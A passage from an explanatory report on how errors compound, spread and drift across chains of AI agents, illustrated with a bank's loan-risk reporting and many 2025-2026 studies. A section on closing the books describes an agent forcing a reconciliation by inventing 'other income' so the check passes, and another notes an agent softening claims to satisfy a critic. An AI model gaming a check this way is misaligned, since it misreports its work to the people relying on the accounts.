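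Removing old answers from the history also helped non-thinking models, but taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little. A pipeline can get some of the same benefit by starting each agent without its predecessors' failed attempts, though the agent still receives any wrong figures they pass on as input.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in more realistic work. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this jump may come from difficult tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that errors cause further errors, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

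Other experiments on repetitive tasks found that accuracy can collapse suddenly. Hou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models tasks such as replacing letters in a string and adding integers. Accuracy fell faster with length than the product rule allows, and the results ruled out independent errors for every model and task in the study. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that accuracy collapses because small inaccuracies build up in the mechanism that picks out relevant parts of the text, and the model makes a visible mistake once they pass a threshold. Their formula matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. An agent that copies a long table might therefore do well up to a certain length and then deteriorate quickly.

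### Measurements on chains of tasks

In the most direct test of the product rule on recent models, the models did much better than the rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks in simulated business systems, such as renewing an expired login or finding the last page of a list. The models did the tasks both individually and in chains of up to 20. They succeeded on individual tasks 93% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the tasks in each 20-task chain gave a prediction that the models would complete 41% of these chains, but they completed 74%. These figures leave out two of the eleven simulated systems, in which no model completed the full chain. Even with those two included, GPT-5.5 completed 73% of the chains, while the rule predicted 35%.

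Part of the gap comes from the grading. A model passed a chain if it got the final result right, along with every earlier step that later steps depended on, so mistakes elsewhere did not count. Failures were also concentrated in certain chains, because a model that could handle the early tasks in one system could usually handle the later ones. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed. The grading would suit a report in which only the conclusion matters, but it would be too lenient for a regulatory filing in which every figure has to be right.

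In 77% of the failed runs on the nine remaining systems, the agent did the work correctly but then gave a faulty final answer, for example with a wrong value or a missing field. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the systems, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. Still, they show that an agent can make errors when reporting its own correct calculations.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), however, which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, found that some models' success rates fell faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the rule predicts 33.0%. The paper concludes that reliability generally falls faster than the rule predicts, but its averages make this less certain. Average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the rule predicts a drop to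 34% for a model with exactly the average short-task score. This comparison is rough because the models differed widely.

Results fall on both sides of the prediction, so it makes sense to treat the rule as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reaches the same view. It adds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that no one can yet reliably predict which. If reporting pipelines behave like this, a bank could see many clean reports in a row and still have little idea how bad the next faulty one will be.

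Long tasks can also go wrong at the start. *Beyond pass@1* reports that the model GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. The product rule cannot explain this increase, because the first part comes before errors have had time to build up.

Zhao tested this effect with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result fed into the next step. One version of each problem had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the shared steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when the task continued. Three more experiments, one with a different model, showed the same effect. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Both models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may differ for a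 large model reading a bank's returns.

The experiments give some support for dividing long jobs among several agents. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. This may be partly because the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in its context. In a pipeline, however, the new task starts from the previous agent's output, which may contain an error such as a misread 269.

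## What happens to a wrong figure as agents pass it on?

A wrong figure usually changes form as it moves along a chain. In the loan example, a misread digit became a statement that lending was within the limit. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed 346 wrong figures through a chain of this kind. Their experiment is the closest published one to a reporting pipeline.

The chain has four agents. A researcher copies figures from documents that American companies file with the securities regulator, and is the only agent that sees those documents. An analyst uses the researcher's text to calculate ratios and year-to-year changes. A writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks whether the narrative contradicts itself.

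The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers written by experts. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions whose answers had no numbers to alter, and had a language model expand the other 140 into longer analytical tasks. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures in its text. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The program logged every change so that Singh and Pawar could look for the wrong figures in each later text.

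### From a number to a judgement

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing. The researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst compares the wrong figure with the previous year's and finds a rise of 8.3%. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the text.

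The error gets harder to check at each step. At first, anyone with the filing can compare one number with one line. A checker who sees only the 8.3% has to find the costs for both years and repeat the calculation. "Significant cost headwinds" contains no number, so the checker first has to work out which figures would make it true. The reviewer's approval adds no evidence, although a reader may well treat it as a second opinion.

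The error can also produce new ones. If $71.2 billion is 8.3% more than the year before, the earlier figure was about $65.7 billion, and the true $63.1 billion would be a fall of 4%. The writer has explained a rise that never happened with a cause that no source mentions. Anyone who later corrected the $71.2 billion would also have to remove the percentage and the reference to supply chain disruptions.

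Errors that agents introduce themselves can also go unnoticed for many steps. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled, the problem became visible a median of 8.5 steps after an agent misread information (10 cases) and five steps after an agent invented a fact (25 cases). With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

### How many errors the checkers noticed

Singh and Pawar applied two checkers to each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was told to act as a financial auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers, quoted evidence from the filings, and the researcher's text before the changes. The table gives the share of the 346 planted figures that each checker flagged.

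| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Numeric matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The number of errors each checker caught fell most between the researcher's text and the analyst's, and changed little after the reviewer's edits. Both checkers missed 82 of the planted figures (23.7%) in the final text. Singh and Pawar conclude that the handoffs make errors almost irreversibly harder to detect. In 13 cases, however, a checker caught an error in the final text that both had missed in the writer's text.

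The 23.7% also includes figures that may have done no harm. The matcher can flag a wrong number only if it is in the text, so a figure that the writer left out counts as undetected, as does one hidden inside a ratio. In a later run of the chain without any checks, 92.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's text, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. Some of this loss is probably ordinary omission, because a short narrative has no room for every number. Singh and Pawar do not separate the omitted figures from the hidden ones, so the share that misled readers without either checker noticing could be anywhere up to 23.7%.

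The share could be higher in a live pipeline, because the matcher could consult the correct answers, including the researcher's own text from before the changes. A bank could compare an extracted figure with the source document, but it would have no correct version of its own report to check against.

The judge's results are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar do not report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures, and a judge that called every figure suspicious would catch all the errors. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) found frequent false alarms in a test with 43 correct sets of company accounts and 62 that contained one altered number. Nine of 14 model runs flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts. One run raised no false alarms and caught every error, but it caught only 79% once the altered numbers were rounded as they would be in real accounts.

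Singh and Pawar also tested whether better models would detect more errors. They gave four other models the same instructions and the researcher's text, where the errors are easiest to find.

| Model | Planted figures flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% |

The four added models caught between 71% and 98% of the wrong percentages, but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, whereas a cost that is 20% too high may look normal. Singh and Pawar think detection has a structural limit, because a model without the source cannot tell a plausible wrong number from a plausible right one. They project that even Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% in the final text. They did not run it on the later texts, so the projection assumes that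 its performance would decline at the rate they measured for GPT-4o.

The argument for a ceiling is sound, but the test does not show where the ceiling is. The best model did much better than the others, and newer ones may do better still. On the other hand, FinanceBench uses public filings, so a model may have memorized some of the true figures in training, which it could not have done with a subsidiary's loan to a private borrower. The planted errors were also larger than many real ones. The misread 269 is only 9% below the true 296, a smaller change than any the program made to a dollar amount.

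### Checking at the end or at every handoff

In the last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the whole chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, and another used the numeric matcher to check the finished report. In the third, the matcher checked the text at each of the three handoffs, marked any wrong figure it found, and gave the next agent the corrected value to use.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
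|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted figures flagged in time to correct them | 0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Reports with no planted figures left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks raised the number of reports without a planted figure from 28 of 140 to 96. Singh and Pawar also conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

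The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the final check could flag errors in the finished report but not correct them, so flagged errors still counted as survivors. The agents in the first two versions therefore did the same work, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is random variation between runs. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back for correction.

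The first experiment gives a rough idea of how well such a check might work. The matcher in that experiment flagged 67.1% of the planted figures in the final text, while at least one handoff check flagged 76.9% here. The ten-point gap is only approximate because the two experiments used different models and slightly different rounding tolerances. But it is much smaller than the gap between 58.4% and 16.2%, and some of the figures the matcher missed were probably no longer in the text.

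Checking early is still worthwhile because errors take less work to correct. After the first handoff, correcting the Boeing error means changing one number. By the end, someone also has to redo the calculation and rewrite the explanation.

### How much each check contributed

Singh and Pawar calculate an escape rate for each handoff check: 24.6% for the first, 48.3% for the second and 89.3% for the third. They take the last rate to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they enter a narrative. But all three rates are shares of the original 346 planted figures, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's text when the third check ran, so it could not have flagged more than that.

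An escape rate should count only the errors that reach the check. The last column of the table shows the rate recalculated this way from the published figures.

| Check on | Planted figures still in the text | Planted figures flagged | Published escape rate | Escape rate among figures still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's text | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst's text | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
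| Writer's text | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

On this basis, the second check did almost as well as the first. The third still missed more than half, but it was left with harder figures, which the earlier checks had missed or agents had kept despite a warning.

The three checks also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the published rates would mean that 10.6% of the errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) escaped all three checks and about 89% were caught. In fact 76.9% were caught, only 1.5 points more than the first check caught alone. One would expect this from running the same program three times with the same reference answers. If the program cannot match "71200" with "$71.2B" at the first handoff, it will probably fail at the second as well. A different kind of check, such as recalculating the ratios, might have caught more.

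Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first check, which they say is worth more than the other two combined. But they did not test the first check alone, and their counts cast some doubt on the claim. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted figures, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text afterwards. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 45% of the planted figures were flagged and still appeared in that text. The big drop came one step later, after the second check. Some of it was ordinary omission by the writer, but the second warning may also have contributed.

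### Corrections that did not reach the report

The handoff checks caught 266 of the planted figures. In 87 of these cases, about a third, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent failed to pass on the right one, which left a gap in the analysis. A report on the borrower group might then omit the second subsidiary's loan, and an omission is harder to spot than a wrong figure.

The correct value reached the final report for 54.0% of the planted figures when the chain included checks. The chain without checks had no way to correct the figures, but its rate was still 26.6%, probably because the researcher's text also gave the right number somewhere else. The checks therefore seem to have added about 27 points.

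Singh and Pawar blame the gaps for most of the drop in quality, from 4.44 with a check at the end to 3.93 with checks at every handoff. They rule out false alarms as the main cause because only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Random variation may also have contributed. The chain with no check and the chain with a check at the end differed by 0.28 points, although neither made corrections and their agents did the same work. The chain with checks at every handoff scored only 0.23 points lower than the one with no check. The score also measured consistency without regard to the facts, so a fluent report built on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

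Counting the wrong figures left in a report can overstate how far an error spread, because a sentence such as "the first draft gave costs of $71.2 billion, which was wrong" contains the planted figure without repeating the error. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding because of this problem. In that experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one of them had instructions that named the wrong city. Letting the agents read each other's messages appeared to spread the mistake. The messages behind that finding no longer exist, so Rodrigues had three language models label messages from a later, unpublished version of the experiment, which had shown the same apparent spread. By majority vote, the models judged that 49 of 50 messages from the other two agents only reported the wrong city as someone else's claim.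 The agents had been asked to point out discrepancies. No human has checked the new labels yet.

In the financial chain without checks, the later agents had little reason to doubt the planted figures, so they probably presented most of the surviving ones as fact. With handoff checks, an agent might quote both the wrong number and its correction. That could explain why so many flagged figures remained in the analyst's text, and it would mean that 16.2% overstates the remaining errors.

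### Would a final check with full lineage do as badly?

The reviewer in this chain had neither the filings nor the earlier agents' work. With full lineage, a reviewer could trace the "cost headwinds" back to the line in the filing, which in principle undoes the damage caused by the changes of form. Singh and Pawar did not test this, or chains that pass structured data with citations instead of free text.

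Related experiments suggest that keeping a full record of agents' work would help models judge it correctly. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) asked seven language models to judge records of agents' work, first in full and then with parts hidden. When the hidden part was work that one agent had delegated to another, 30.9% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or went missing. Across all the ways of hiding information, restoring the record brought back 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had stayed correct without it.

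However, a complete record did not make the judges reliable. Even with the full record, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 65% to 69% on one of the four task sets, depending on the prompt. The judges were also assessing whether agents had acted correctly or safely, which is a different job from tracing a number to a filing.

Lineage can also prevent a claim from changing. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents, each running a small model, summarised claims in turn. The claims had too little evidence to support or refute them. When the agents passed on plain text, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning to the end if all five agents used the same model, and 31.3% did if each used a different one. When each claim travelled with a record of its source, evidence and history, the shares rose to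 97.0% with the same model and 95.7% with different models. Part of the gain may come from the format, since the claim had its own field and the agents could simply copy it.

No agent in that experiment checked whether a claim was true, so the record would preserve a wrong figure as reliably as a right one. This is still useful in a reporting pipeline. If one agent misreads a figure as 269 and later agents repeat 269, the error is easier to compare with the source than a phrase like "modest growth" would be.

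The comparison has to be with the original source. In *ProvenanceTrace*, Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) split the investment advice of an eight-agent system into 23,093 claims and found support for 87.4% of them in the agents' logs. Such logs contain what the agents wrote as well as what they retrieved, so a misread 269 would be supported by the extracting agent's own table. Saxena and colleagues planted no errors, so the 87.4% does not show how many errors this kind of check would catch.

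### Agents that see the question and all earlier answers

Errors shrank in a study where every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved version. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on questions about ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire.

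Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The score combines each claim's similarity to a set of reference facts with a language model's assessment. The score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last in chains of three agents, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two. But factual accuracy, which they measured separately, got slightly worse, falling from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the shorter ones.

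The fate of individual claims helps to explain how both measures could fall.

| What happened to the claim | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| The agent weakened the error | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| The error stayed the same | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| The error got worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| The agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
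| The meaning changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected errors much more often than they made them worse, especially at the second handoff. But they also lowered the score by deleting claims, and some of their edits damaged correct claims. A risk report could likewise look more reliable if an agent removed a figure it was unsure of.

Some of the improvement, a fall in the score, came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always went third, so those results cannot separate the effect of going third from the effect of using Llama. A further test ran the models in six different orders. In the two orders where GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it went first. Being later in the chain therefore seems to account for more than half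 of the fall. Accuracy in those two orders was about 0.79, so the loss of accuracy may have come from Llama rather than the length of the chain.

These agents could repair errors partly because a model can correct a false statement about a familiar subject, such as photosynthesis, from memory. They also had the original question to keep them on track. A clean copy of the question seems to limit the damage in other arrangements too. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a factual error lowered accuracy by two to four points when one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did.

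In the loan example, agents that could see the question and every earlier answer would still need the subsidiary's return, because no model learned the true figure in training. When Jamshidi and colleagues compared the chain of three with simpler methods, a single model that could consult retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the chain.

Their hallucination score would also be a poor guide to errors like this one. Changing €269 million to €296 million leaves a sentence almost identical by most measures of similarity, so the similarity half of the score would barely change. The language model's assessment might not help either, since both amounts are plausible. Jamshidi and colleagues describe plans for chains of five and seven agents and for runs with planted errors, but they report no results for either. It is therefore still unknown whether agents with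 this much context would catch a planted financial figure.

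## What do repeated summarising and editing change?

A program planted the wrong figures in the financial chain. A report can also go wrong when every input is correct, because each agent that condenses, rephrases or edits a text may change its meaning a little. This gradual change, or *drift*, can leave every number intact.

Suppose the bank in the loan example has corrected its misread figure, so its papers now show lending of €803 million against the limit of €800 million. The risk department adds a sentence about what might happen next. Three agents then summarise it in turn, for a department head, the risk committee and the full board.

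| Version | Text | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk department | Lending to the group, now €803 million, could fall to €740 million by June if it sells its shipping business, according to the group's own forecast. | |
| First summary | Lending to the group, now €803 million, could fall to €740 million by June if it sells its shipping business. | Who made the forecast |
| Second summary | Lending to the group, now €803 million, could fall to €740 million by June. | The condition |
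| Third summary | Lending to the group, now €803 million, will fall to €740 million by June. | The uncertainty |

Both amounts and the date are right in every version. But the board reads that the breach will end by itself, although the risk department knew only that the borrower hoped to sell a business. If the board had known this, it might have asked for early repayment.

### Summaries that claim more than their source

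Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often a single summary claims more than the text it condenses. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a conclusion as "generalized" if it described a whole category of people instead of those in the study, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

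In one study, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a safety claim that was not in the study's conclusion.

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did.

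| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nobody has established why. Specialists who summarised full medical articles for a journal's digest did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the original articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

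The definition is strict: it even counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase", which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Their counts therefore measure how often models changed the scope of a conclusion, and the share of harmful changes must be lower.

Summarising can easily make a risk report misleading. "Arrears fell everywhere except in the south" can become "arrears fell", which drops an exception. "Losses on new mortgages were low" can become "mortgage losses were low", which extends the claim to older loans that nobody examined. If a summary combines loans that are a month overdue with loans that are a year overdue, the total is still right, but the reader can no longer estimate the bank's likely losses.

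Newer models still make changes of this kind. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A separate model judged whether the original or the rewritten sentence sounded more certain. The level of certainty changed in 30% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

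In the radiology reports, the effect grew with repetition. The small Claude model made 20% of sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. The exact percentages are uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, although the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did.

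Instructions also affect whether editing adds or removes hedges. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a writing agent revised its drafts after criticism. Three runs reached a third draft, and in all three the text had gained hedges, in one case rising from 2.4 to 9.4 per thousand words. Across one larger comparison, the average increase was slight. According to the paper, the agent softened its claims to satisfy the critic without reconsidering the analysis. Like the loss of hedges in a summary, adding them this way does not reflect a change in the evidence.

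Changing a model's settings is not a dependable remedy either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that removing most of the randomness from word choice cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word made models distort certainty more. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a bank would have to test the setting on its own reports.

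### Passing a text on a hundred times

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used small models from 2024 or earlier (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and, in some tests, Gemma 2 9B). After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what share of the individual claims in the resulting English text were supported by the original.

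The results depended heavily on which languages the text passed through. Translating into French and back did little damage per round, while Thai did much more. On the hardest route, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, and the share of supported claims was down to 5.4% by round 10 and 4% at round 100. The loss levelled off because almost no supported claims were left. When the models simply rephrased news articles in English, accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

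In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 appeared in every version in the published example, but in these later versions it was no longer the value of a car, and the currency had changed from pounds to dollars.

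Few reporting pipelines translate anything even ten times, and a larger model would probably do better. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a test closer to summarising, with the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. Each agent received only the previous agent's message and was told to share the important parts with the next agent.

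After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details (34%) remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed at about nine. The details that remained here were a stable core of the story. People, places and the main sum of money tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. In the sentence about the borrower group, such a chain would probably keep the €803 million and drop "according to the group's own forecast".

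The 34% does not measure failure, because the instruction invited the agents to leave things out. The order of the losses is more worrying, because a pipeline with four or five handoffs operates in the early, steep part of the curve, where information about how far to trust a claim is already being lost.

In a companion experiment, texts that began with different levels of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence, so cautious texts became bolder and categorical ones milder. People who read the relayed versions gave them higher credibility ratings than other people gave the originals, but remembered fewer facts. A board member's impression that a summary reads well is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful.

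### Editing the same document again and again

Agents in a pipeline also make edits that should keep all of a document's content, as when one agent sorts a list of loans and another divides it by country. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this kind of editing in 52 fields, including accounting.

The researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. In one pair, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files by date. If it makes no mistakes, it ends with the original ledger. A program compares the result with the original, using rules written for each kind of document, so a changed amount lowers the score but a harmless change of format does not. Each edit runs in a new session, so the model has the current document but no memory of earlier versions.

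The table shows the average score after 2, 10 and 20 edits, where 100 means nothing was lost. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one pair of edits lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
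| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Models often returned a document almost unharmed for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more at once, though averaging across runs makes the damage look gradual. These large losses made up at least 80% of the total damage for every model. About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had none in 20 edits, so someone who checked only a few of its documents could easily conclude that the process was safe.

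The damage accumulated, though more slowly than the product rule predicts. GPT 5.4's first pair of edits preserved 94.3% of the document. At that rate, 56% would have remained after ten pairs, but 71.5% did. One reason is that tasks came up more than once. When GPT 5.4 repeated the same pair of edits ten times, it kept 87% of the document, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. In a longer test, it lost about 27 points in the first 20 edits and another 14 in the next 80, and the loss had not levelled off by the end.

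Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice because the document keeps its length and shape. Plain prose degraded somewhat more than numerical or repetitive text. Models also did slightly worse on tasks that required splitting, merging or classifying, where an agent can put a loan in the wrong category, than on purely local changes. Document length made a bigger difference. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60 on documents of about 10,000, which is still short for a bank's risk report.

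Giving the models tools to edit files and run code did not help in this test, but the tools were basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is reasonable. For example, a bank can sort its loans with ordinary software that leaves the amounts unchanged, instead of asking a language model to retype the whole list.

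Models have improved quickly, with the score after 20 edits rising from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. The best models in the study date from early 2026 and already have successors, so current losses are probably smaller. Large failures may persist even as scores improve, since Laban and colleagues found that stronger models still had them, mainly later and less often.

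### Closing the books every month

Accounts carry errors forward because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In summer 2025, Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, which tested leading models on a year of real accounts from a software subscription business. Penrose develops AI for accounting, so it stood to gain if general-purpose models looked unfit for the job.

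At the end of each month, accountants "close the books" by recording what the business earned and owed and checking the balances against records such as bank statements. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a qualified accountant. After the first month, the best were within 1%, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, but the results got worse as the year went on. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that some models could not finish even one month.

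Lee also notes that models fell back on cash-basis accounting, which records money when it moves. Suppose a customer pays €12,000 in January for a year's subscription. Under the usual rules, the company earns €1,000 of this each month and owes the customer the rest of the service. A model that books all €12,000 as January revenue overstates that month by €11,000 and understates each of the next eleven months by €1,000. The recorded bank balance is correct either way, so checking it against the bank statement would not expose the mistake.

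Requiring two figures to match can introduce errors. If the books show €4,000 less in the bank than the statement does, someone should look for the missing transaction. An agent told to make the two agree can instead add €4,000 of "other income". The check then passes, but the accounts contain income the company never earned, and the real transaction is still missing. The next month's opening balance appears correct, so nobody has a reason to investigate. If the missing transaction turns up later and the agent records it too, the books count the same money twice.

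Results from another benchmark, FinBalance, are consistent with forced balancing. Models had to turn source documents into accounting entries and then into a balance sheet. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports large gaps between the balance sheets the models presented and those that followed from their own entries. Adjusting the final statement to look right would produce such a gap, but so would arithmetic errors.

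In 2026 tests, models did well on single tasks but worse on the full process. In Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the leading models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses more accurately than outsourced accountants did. ERP News reported in April that models in DualEntry's benchmark scored above 90% on classification and on individual entries but fell sharply at the month-end close. In a later run, no model exceeded 85% overall, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). Digits sells an automated ledger that competes with the models it tested, and DualEntry sells accounting software. Scores on separate tasks also don't measure whether a newer model would keep one company's books accurate for a whole year, which was the hard part of AccountingBench.

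### What a summary may leave out

A program that checks numbers against their source would accept all four versions of the sentence about the borrower group. It would also accept the merged loan categories, because their total is correct, and perhaps the $50,000 in compensation if it ignored currencies. The mistakes are in the words that specify what a number refers to and how far readers can rely on it.

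General similarity measures are not much better at finding errors. Laban and colleagues compared several with their own detailed scoring. For documents that stayed roughly the same length, even the best alternative, GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. Language-model judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors.

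Every summary leaves something out, so a check cannot require every detail to be kept. A sensible starting point is the test in BCBS 239's completeness principle, which lets a bank omit something if the omission would not change a decision. In the example, the board does not need to know that the business for sale is in shipping, so "if a planned sale goes through" would be enough. The summary could also leave out the source of the forecast if the bank's own analysts had reached the same figure. It has to keep the condition, because without the sale there is no reason to expect lending to fall.

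An agent that has no room for the condition could leave out the forecast. The board would then read that lending is €803 million, which is less informative but true. Removing a whole claim is often safer than removing only its caveat, but it can also do harm. If the sale were nearly certain, a board that had not heard of it might demand a repayment that the bank did not need.

Broader wording can also be legitimate. If the bank has examined its older mortgages and found low losses there too, "mortgage losses were low" is a fair statement. But an agent that has only the report on new mortgages has no basis for writing it, because the support comes from the analysis of older mortgages.

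Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the reader. A department head who knows about the planned sale may not need the condition spelled out, but a board member who has never heard of the sale does. In the example, the problem begins when the second agent writes for people who know less than the department head did. The text it received no longer includes the origin of the forecast, so the agent cannot restore it. If each agent compares its summary only with the version it received, it will find one small omission. To see the full change, someone has to compare the board's sentence with the risk department's.

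## Does the way agents are connected make errors grow?

In most of the examples so far, agents worked in a line, each passing its output to the next. Builders can also have several agents do the same job and vote, or put one agent in charge of the rest. The connections determine which agents an error can reach and whether any of them still has a correct version to compare it with.

### Five arrangements

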